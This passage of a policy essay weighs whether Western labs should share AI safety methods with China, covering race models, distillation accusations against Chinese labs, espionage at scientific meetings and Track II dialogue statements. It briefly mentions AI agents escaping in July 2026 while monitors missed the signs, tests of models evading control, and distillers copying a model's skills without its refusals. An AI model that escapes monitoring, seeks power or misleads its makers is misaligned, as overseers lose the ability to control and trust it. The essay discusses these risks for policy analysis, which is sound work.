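A rival could use the information in several ways. If it learned that American AI was very strong in cyber defence, it could spend more on getting past that defence or compete in another area. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was fragile, it could attack the grid. It might also act more boldly if it knew what it faced.

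The reply is that much of this information is already public for released models, because companies and government testers publish results. The information worth protecting is about unreleased models. A lab could weaken the signal by running the same set of tests on every model, so that running any one test would reveal little. This wouldn't help when researchers identified a new danger and had to write a new test. Rivals who infer a capability from a test can also be wrong, as Guest and Williams point out, and a cautious lab might frighten them by testing for something its models can't do.

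### Whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous

Disclosure might also affect how carefully both sides build AI. Two formal models reach different conclusions about this.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.9, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 1.0. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, which here is 80 percent.

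Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an *e* of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 10 percent when the lead is 0.9 and 70 percent when it is 0.3. In a close race, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead of a rival that is willing to cut its own.

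For two teams with full enmity, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything. Only weak teams gamble when capabilities are private, and a weak team wins only if its opponent is also weak, whereas public capabilities lead two strong teams to gamble too if they are close in capability.

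Even in this model, openness sometimes lowers the risk. If *e* is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.4, so that cutting safety matters more than capability, the risk is 82 percent with private information and 73 percent with public information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version, with two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is:

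P(*i* wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)))

As before, *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* is "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead wins. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the highest score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

The disagreement depends on this assumption. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, the advantage from cutting safety is too small to tempt two close rivals. Openness still helps because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

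Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, spurred competition by showing the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched a satellite four months later.

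How decisive the AI race is remains a matter of judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high once everyone knows what to build. Someone who thinks a small lead will compound, because AI speeds up AI research, should assume high decisiveness and worry about disclosure. Anthropic's *2028* rejects the idea of a finish line and predicts a continuing contest, which fits neither model well, since each has a single winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which is closer to AI, where many companies release models. The risk was higher in that version because each side got only part of the benefit of its own caution.

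Both models have a larger gap on the question of sharing. They assume that each unit of safety gained means a unit of performance lost, and leave out the possibility that a good alignment method would reduce that loss. They are therefore relevant to what a lab reveals about its strength, but offer little guidance on whether it should explain a method. Guest and Williams consider the effect of disclosure on racing unclear and think the military concerns are a firmer reason for care. They note that security agencies often assume the worst about a rival, in which case accurate information could calm a race.

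### A lead of months

An example illustrates RAND's argument that even months could matter. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research at American labs six months before it does so at Chinese labs. In those six months, the American labs make a year's progress at the old pace. If a shared method brings the Chinese labs to that point a month sooner, the American lead shrinks by two months of progress at the old pace.

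Anthropic, which hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, adds that a state could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had access to it first.

The usual reply is that Chinese researchers will find the same methods anyway, and RAND largely accepts this. But rediscovery also reduces the benefit of sharing. If Z.ai would discover a method for honest reporting in six months, sharing it now gives Z.ai a better product and everyone else safer models six months earlier. Rediscovery shrinks both sides of the break-even formula, so it can't show on its own that sharing is worthwhile.

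It helps to distinguish between methods when deciding what to share. Chinese companies will probably soon rediscover the methods that improve their products. Nobody at Moonshot has the same commercial reason to look for a way to make models avoid gaining influence, so a lab that kept such a method secret might delay its use in China for years, while adding almost nothing to the Western lead.

The U.S. lead also depends on computing power, and briefing Chinese developers on how to train models to refuse harmful requests wouldn't change how much of it each country has. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis which found that the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14 percent.

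### Better brakes and faster driving

An army may use an AI system it doesn't trust to schedule lorries, but let a more reliable one choose targets. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes" that could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. If a method halves the failure rate but the army gives the system three times as many dangerous tasks, failures rise by 50%.

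RAND is particularly worried about systems that become slightly safer but remain unreliable. Such a system could start a military crisis, or cause an infrastructure accident, such as a power grid failure, with effects beyond China. China's army might have been better off with a system so unreliable that nobody would use it for anything important.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives this objection a formal basis. In its model, two rivals decide in each period whether to wait, deploy a powerful but dangerous version of a technology, or deploy a weaker and safer one. A safety improvement makes a version less likely to cause a disaster, but it can tempt a rival to deploy a version it would otherwise have held back. Sometimes the second effect is larger and the total risk goes up.

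One reply comes from the same model, in which safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will deploy dangerous AI anyway and have less caution to lose. If the Chinese army is already using DeepSeek models for drones and cyberattacks, as Anthropic reports, it isn't waiting for safer AI. The evidence for the first objection therefore weakens this one, but doesn't remove it, since the army may still be keeping AI out of its most dangerous tasks, such as nuclear warning.

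The size of the improvement also matters. A method that prevents nearly all failures can still lower their total number after a large increase in use, but one that prevents only a tenth of them can't. Labs have little evidence of how much their methods reduce failures in long-running agents, where the methods would be most useful, so the objection is hardest to answer there.

### Obedience to the Party

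In China, the Party has power over AI developers, and the police may use their models. A model that did exactly what the Party or the police intended could be an ideal tool for censoring people or informing on them.

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. Human enforcers can refuse an order or warn a friend. Unreliable AI also limits repression to some extent, because it misses things and makes mistakes, and better alignment would remove some of these failures.

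Western help would probably make little difference to ordinary censorship, because Chinese developers already train their models to follow the Party line. The objection is more serious for AI agents that work for weeks with little supervision. A security ministry that wanted to read millions of messages would need agents that kept to their instructions, and developers everywhere still find such agents difficult to build.

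Supporters can answer that an AI system nobody controls would be worse for Chinese citizens than one their government controls. This answer is good if the method prevents a catastrophe, but weaker if it mainly prevents everyday mistakes, because some of those mistakes protect people. A lab could prefer to share methods with a narrow purpose, such as training models to refuse to help make pathogens. It couldn't add a lasting rule against helping with repression, because the recipient would control the training and could leave it out.

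### The distillation dispute

Opponents also doubt that Chinese companies would keep to any agreement. In 2026 their main evidence was a series of accusations about distillation.

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI said it had been a victim too. None of the accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In April the White House took up the complaint in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

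Anthropic then accused Alibaba, in a letter to members of Congress, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, Lawfare reported. Anthropic wrote that such campaigns would help Chinese companies reach the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview sooner and would benefit the Chinese army.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. CyberScoop reported that they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies'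 development strategy.

Anthropic published new figures that month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists five of the seven labs involved. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily rate.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
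| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies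 also use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures.

In June, the same newspaper had quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, on the Alibaba case. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), he said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly.

The figures come from Anthropic, though three government agencies support the general accusation. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method. That answers the complaint about the technique but not the one about fraudulent accounts. As EconoTimes notes, the published numbers don't show how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

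If the accusations are true, a lab shouldn't rely on a promise from one of these companies to use a private briefing only for safety. Publishing a method requires no such promise. Supporters can also argue that distillation makes safeguards more urgent. A company that distils Claude chooses which answers to train on, so it can copy Claude's programming skill and leave out its refusals. Chinese models could then gain dangerous abilities faster than safeguards.

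Distillation may be becoming less of a problem. In October Anthropic said its new defences had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes. If that lasts, Chinese developers will have fewer ways to learn from American models without permission, and a private briefing will be more valuable to them.

### Safety talks as a bargaining chip

Beijing could also refuse to discuss safety unless Washington relaxed its limits on chips. Since Chhabra and many others see chips as the main American advantage, relaxing the limits could hurt the United States far more than sharing any alignment method. There is little direct evidence of such a demand. Guest and Williams mention complaints by American policymakers that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue, but they don't report a case in which Beijing asked for chips in return for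 safety talks. China's commerce ministry did accuse Washington in September of seeking a monopoly over computing power, so looser chip limits would be an obvious request.

A company can't make this trade, because only the government can change the chip rules. A lab also doesn't need anything from Beijing to publish a method. The objection therefore applies to talks between governments, and Washington can deal with it by keeping chips off the agenda.

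A bargain could also work in America's favour. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both sides gain by keeping to it. A government that had already published everything would have less to offer, which is a reason to hold back some methods even if they are safe to share.

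### Which objections apply to which kind of sharing

The last column of this table concerns methods with a low capability externality, such as power aversion or a filter for questions about pathogens.

| Objection | Discussing published work | Publishing a new method | Private exchange | Does a low externality remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and surveillance use | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
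| Disclosure of capabilities | Barely | Yes, but the lab can check the text first | Yes, most of all | No |
| Lost lead | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Bolder use | Barely | Yes | Yes | Only if the method doesn't make risky uses more reliable |
| Obedience to the Party | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bad faith | No | No | Yes | Mostly, because there is little to abuse |
| Bargaining | No | No | Only in government talks | No |

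Sharing low-externality methods can still reveal details of the systems they protect, because some of the methods depend on those details. Guest and Williams warn of this risk in anomaly detection, power aversion and multi-agent safety, the three areas they otherwise recommend. A lab could reduce the risk by demonstrating the method on a downloaded Chinese model instead of its own.

RAND would avoid most of these problems by discussing topics such as risk management and incident reporting instead of technical methods. In January 2025 it noted that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from Chinese experience. It concedes that even these talks might encourage bolder use of AI, but they would rarely reveal sensitive technical details and wouldn't give a Chinese developer a better way to train a model.

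## Espionage risks when scientists meet

A workshop on incident reporting can be useful to a spy even if its agenda is harmless. An American engineer speaking there may also know how their company is training its next model, and another guest can bring that up over dinner. Harm can also come from the topic alone, as when an engineer explains a sensitive method to a Chinese colleague who has no link to any intelligence service. Organisers can deal with a sensitive topic by changing the agenda, but to deal with spying they have to consider who is coming, what those people know and who might contact them afterwards.

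### How collectors work

Security services use the word "elicitation" for drawing out information in what seems to be ordinary conversation. An FBI leaflet describes a trick called bracketing, in which the collector mentions a high and a low figure and waits for a correction. Suppose a fellow guest remarks to an engineer that her lab must spend somewhere between 5 and 30 percent of its computing on reinforcement learning. If she replies that it's nearer the top of that range, a competitor has learned something the lab never published, and she may not remember the remark as a question. Deliberate mistakes work in much the same way, because scientists like to correct errors. The FBI suggests pointing the questioner to public sources, or saying that the security office would have to approve an answer.

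Intelligence officers often use a first meeting only to create a reason for a second. The best-documented example involves jet engines rather than AI. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, paid him $3,500 while claiming to work for a provincial science association. Xu's later requests became more specific, and he eventually asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

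Agents also approach scientists online, usually posing as recruiters or consultants. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain this way. Offering a paid report or a visiting post gives the agent a reason to keep asking questions, and the money makes it awkward for the scientist to stop answering.

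Phones and laptops are a separate weakness, because a thief can copy their data without the owner saying anything. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, advises academics who travel to conferences to decide beforehand what they can share and to take only the devices and data they need, which limits what a thief could copy.

Some participants are also easier to pressure than others. Carlsson (2025) points out in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, that the authorities can use family or property in China as leverage over someone living abroad. Giving up Chinese citizenship doesn't remove that leverage. A researcher who is loyal to an American employer may still be pressured with, for example, a threat to a parent's pension.

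### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Discussions of Chinese espionage nearly always cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which says that organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". They must also keep secret any intelligence work they know about, so a scientist who had received a request for help might be breaking the law by warning the hosts. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies make such requests, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases, for obstructing their work.

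Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads the law broadly. Earlier security laws mostly required citizens to protect China from spies, while this one requires them to help China's own. It doesn't define "intelligence" or distinguish obstructing an officer from merely failing to help. It also adopts Xi Jinping's idea of comprehensive national security, which Tanner thinks could bring almost any subject within the law's scope.

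Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, doubted in 2024 that the drafters meant Article 7 to make people take an active part in gathering information. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, has argued that Article 7 authorises only defensive work. The article has no penalty of its own. Article 11 describes the intelligence that agencies should collect as information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, which doesn't obviously include a San Francisco lab's training method. Article 8 also requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals.

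A May 2017 draft expressly listed companies and social groups among those who had to help, while the final version mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner saw this as a softening, though perhaps not one that would much relieve foreign firms, but Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word "organisations" to cover every kind.

The dispute matters less in practice than in law. Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. Carlsson reads the law far more broadly, as covering Chinese citizens abroad, but adds that the duty is not new and rests on the party-state's power rather than on any statute. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by Canada's intelligence service, also describes the law as partly codifying existing practice. A Chinese professor would probably find it no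 easier to refuse if Beijing repealed Article 7.

None of this is evidence that a particular professor is collecting information, and most professors will never get such a request. But a Chinese participant can't credibly promise to keep a secret from the Chinese state, even if they want to. It makes more sense for organisers to assume that anything said in the room may reach Beijing than to guess which guest will report it.

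The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist intelligence services. This could happen to employees who never attend a dialogue, so cancelling a workshop in Singapore would not reduce the risk.

### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he began taking files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the company, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer. He uploaded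 the files to a personal cloud account, and prosecutors later counted more than 1,000 of them. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

In 2023 Ding founded a company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, proposing to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned that December.

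A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an official called the theft "a calculated breach of trust". The judge, Vince Chhabria, called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In August he threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He found too little evidence of either.

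The trade-secret convictions stood. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

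Google had already given Ding access to the files, so he didn't need a conference to get them. The job offer and the talent programme fit the pattern that security services warn about, but he took designs for computing infrastructure, which nobody proposes to discuss at a safety workshop. Better controls on downloads would have done more to stop him than a ban on scientific dialogues.

No public case of AI espionage began at a safety dialogue, but this is only moderately reassuring because few such dialogues have taken place. Drawing information out of someone in conversation also leaves no downloaded files for a prosecutor to find, and a person who reveals a useful number at dinner may never realize it.

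The added risk of a dialogue also depends on what other access intelligence collectors already have. NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, attracts well over 10,000 people, and anyone who pays the fee can talk to engineers from the leading labs. A dialogue with 30 participants adds few contacts, but they may be more useful to a collector, because organisers look for senior people with influence and bring them together for several days.

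### What suspicion costs

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It produced some serious prosecutions, including Xu's. But many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions, and prosecutors did not allege that the researcher had passed on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, after his first trial ended without a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme the next month, conceding that it had created a perception of bias against people with ties to China.

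The programme also harmed scientists who were never charged. The Asian American Scholar Forum surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the programme ended, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes a similar effect of Article 7, which led foreign governments to scrutinise Chinese citizens and companies in general. Researchers who speak Chinese and know people at Tsinghua are among the most useful participants in a dialogue, but they also have the most to fear from attending. If they stay away, American delegations will understand less of what is said.

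These meetings can also harm participants who have no Chinese ties. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn that some observers may see participants as consorting with an adversary, which could reduce the participants' influence at home. Some scientists who attended the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War had this problem.

Chinese officials have the same worries about their own researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Western organisers can therefore expect some of the most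 knowledgeable Chinese engineers to decline invitations, and others to come with careful instructions.

Former American officials have argued that talks also give Washington information. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* on a panel that included Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said that talking is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

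Chu was mainly defending talks between officials, but the argument applies to scientists too. It is a good reply to anyone who counts only what Americans might give away, but it also gives Beijing good reason to distrust an American who says the purpose is safety. It doesn't show which side gains more. The United States is ahead in most areas of AI, so its engineers generally have more to reveal about methods. China's developers publish few safety results, so an American may learn more about how carefully they test.

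### Safeguards and their limits

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics, choose people who will follow them and keep the discussion on concepts. They also recommend building trust through shared meals, excursions and some returning participants. This advice is sensible for a dialogue, but the trust-building also helps anyone collecting intelligence, because elicitation works best over meals and recruitment takes repeated contact. Organisers can't remove the risk without also removing much of the reason to meet in person.

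An agreed agenda helps mainly by making off-topic questions easier to notice. In a session on incident reporting, a question about the size of a training run stands out, and the chair can move on. The agenda doesn't restrict informal conversations outside the session, such as those at the hotel bar.

Limiting speakers to published material protects the talk better than the discussion that follows. If someone asks an engineer whether the lab tests for five different dangers, and the engineer says no to four and declines to answer the fifth, listeners can infer that the lab tests for the fifth. Engineers can avoid this by refusing all questions of that type, including those with harmless answers, though this takes practice and makes the discussion rather dull.

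In pre-clearance, the lab's security staff and lawyers approve the slides and likely answers in advance, and can also check the export rules. This works well for prepared remarks, but no reviewer can foresee every question. Reviewers who face blame for a leak and get no credit for a useful exchange will also tend to cut too much.

Briefings before and after the event can address risks the agenda missed. Beforehand, participants can learn which subjects to avoid and how to recognize an approach by someone gathering intelligence. Afterwards, a security officer who hears from several participants may notice that three people asked about the same unreleased model. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that American participants in talks on military AI met Pentagon officials before their 2024 meeting and planned to do so again afterwards. One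 participant, a former senior official, assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but said that was okay because "we actually want to impart information."

That attitude suits people who have come to explain how their side thinks about accidents, but it would be reckless for an engineer who knows how a lab trains its unreleased models. The briefings also make the American scientists sources for their own government, much as China's reported debriefings make Chinese scientists sources for theirs. Telling everyone at the start that participants may report to their governments is more honest, and probably safer, than pretending that they won't.

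Meeting in a third country protects scientists from some of the powers police would have over them in the other side's country. In China, intelligence officers can question people and examine their files under Article 16 of the intelligence law. NCSC warned that Americans there could face penalties for ordinary business activities that Beijing considers espionage. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. But a neutral venue doesn't keep either side's intelligence service away, and Chinese citizens remain under pressure from Beijing wherever they are. It also doesn't fully reassure the Chinese side, since Canada arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at America's request in 2018.

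The most dependable safeguard is to send people who don't know the secrets. A professor who has never seen a lab's training code can't reveal it. The drawback is that such a person may have little to offer a Chinese developer beyond the published papers, and Guest and colleagues want participants with good connections to the organisations that a dialogue hopes to influence. An engineer who investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could explain which signs the monitors missed, but would probably also know a lot about the models involved. The lab could write an account of the failure, clear it and have an academic present it, but then nobody in the room could answer questions that the account left open.

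## What Track II dialogues have proposed and exchanged

Most participants in unofficial AI talks between China and the West are professors, think-tank researchers and former officials, and few know a leading lab's private methods. The three main series are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and a dialogue between China and Europe. Their published records contain principles, warnings and policy proposals, but no evidence that anyone shared an alignment technique. The sessions are closed, so someone may have shared one privately.

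### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. IDAIS had held five meetings by June 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At each meeting, participants discuss risks for a few days and sign a joint statement.

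The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. They called AI safety a global public good and wanted "advances in safety shared widely", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They didn't say which advances to share or with whom, so a lab could endorse their statement and still choose what to publish.

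The March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced more specific proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about any of these. It also recommended visiting-researcher programmes and in-depth workshops. These exchanges would convey far more than a published statement, but the participants set no limits on what visitors could study, which a security official would ask about first.

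IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposes that states make safety a "cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from the competition over capabilities. It also proposes global funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. Independent researchers could publish their results without revealing a lab's trade secrets.

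The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. The participants issued a statement calling for stricter testing by developers, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. They later presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

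The April 2026 dialogue in London focused on misuse. Participants warned that within a year people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had before. They wanted governments to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders and to help companies exchange best practices on safeguards, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

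The London statement also makes the most concrete request of the five for a shared technique. It asks developers and researchers to improve pretraining data filtering and release open-source tools for it. Filtering removes dangerous biology from the training text so the model never learns it, which makes filtering harder to undo than refusal training. The participants didn't consider filtering a lasting solution on its own, but they expected it to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. It suits sharing fairly well because it adds nothing to a model's general ability, and developers can use public tools without a private briefing.

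Participants have had opportunities to explain methods in person. In Beijing they compared research agendas, and in March 2026 the head of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, took a delegation to Tsinghua for a safety seminar. Some participants knew methods first-hand. The Venice signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Yang Yaodong, whose group at Peking University developed Safe RLHF. Yang's group had already published its method and code, but Bowman would have needed Anthropic's permission, and possibly an export licence, to explain anything proprietary.

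### Talks on military risk, and a list of research priorities

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed AI and national security since 2019. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, former American officials who take part, described the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Their main concern is that AI could lead the two countries into a conflict neither wants. They also worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

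Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Governments can disown anything the experts suggest, which frees the experts to try out ideas but also makes it hard for outsiders to know what they exchanged. Nothing Hass and Edelman described resembles an alignment technique. Participants have little reason to share one, because two armies trying to avoid an accidental war need to understand each other's rules for using AI more than each other's training methods.

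The same Tsinghua centre and the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how participants from think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies worked through military scenarios. In one, an AI system that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. In another, an AI-enabled weapon has unintended effects in a war zone, and participants considered whether the system, its operators or their superiors were to blame.

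They recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents. They also wanted defence and foreign-policy officials to attend as observers, which would make the dialogue Track 1.5. The summary does not mention any alignment techniques.

Lab employees are more visible in a process based in Singapore. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives to the conference behind the 2025 Singapore Consensus, alongside leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Participants produced a list of research priorities for assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names contributors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank. A Chinese developer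 can learn from such a list which problems Western researchers consider important, but not how to solve them.

### Ranking topics by sensitivity

Guest and Williams wrote their brief to help organisers choose an agenda. They ask whether people can discuss a topic properly without unpublished technical details, which could spread know-how, and without unpublished information about what a country's AI can do. They sort topics into lower- and higher-risk groups. The finer ranking in this table, from least to most sensitive, is an estimate based on their reasoning.

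| Topic | Risk of spreading know-how | Risk of revealing capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation, international institutions and red lines | Very low | Very low |
| Published research on how AI could fail | Very low | Low, though a delegation's emphasis may be a clue |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Low, unless someone explains how to defeat the defences | Low |
| Developers' audits and risk assessments | Low without technical detail | Moderate, because a new precaution may suggest a new ability |
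| Multi-agent safety, power aversion and anomaly detection | Low | Moderate, if the method depends on the system |
| Tests of a model's ability to evade control | Moderate | Moderate |
| Which dangers regulators should treat as most urgent | Low | High, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Failures in unreleased models | High | High |
| Better ways to train on human feedback | High | Moderate |
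| Tests of a model's offensive abilities | High | High |

The safest topics, such as regulators and red lines, are also the furthest from alignment techniques, and a group could compare them at length without giving a Chinese engineer anything to use. The Western side can still benefit from discussing regulation. The survey of good practice that Guest and Williams rely on seems to have included only people at Western institutions, so Chinese experts may know useful practices that it missed.

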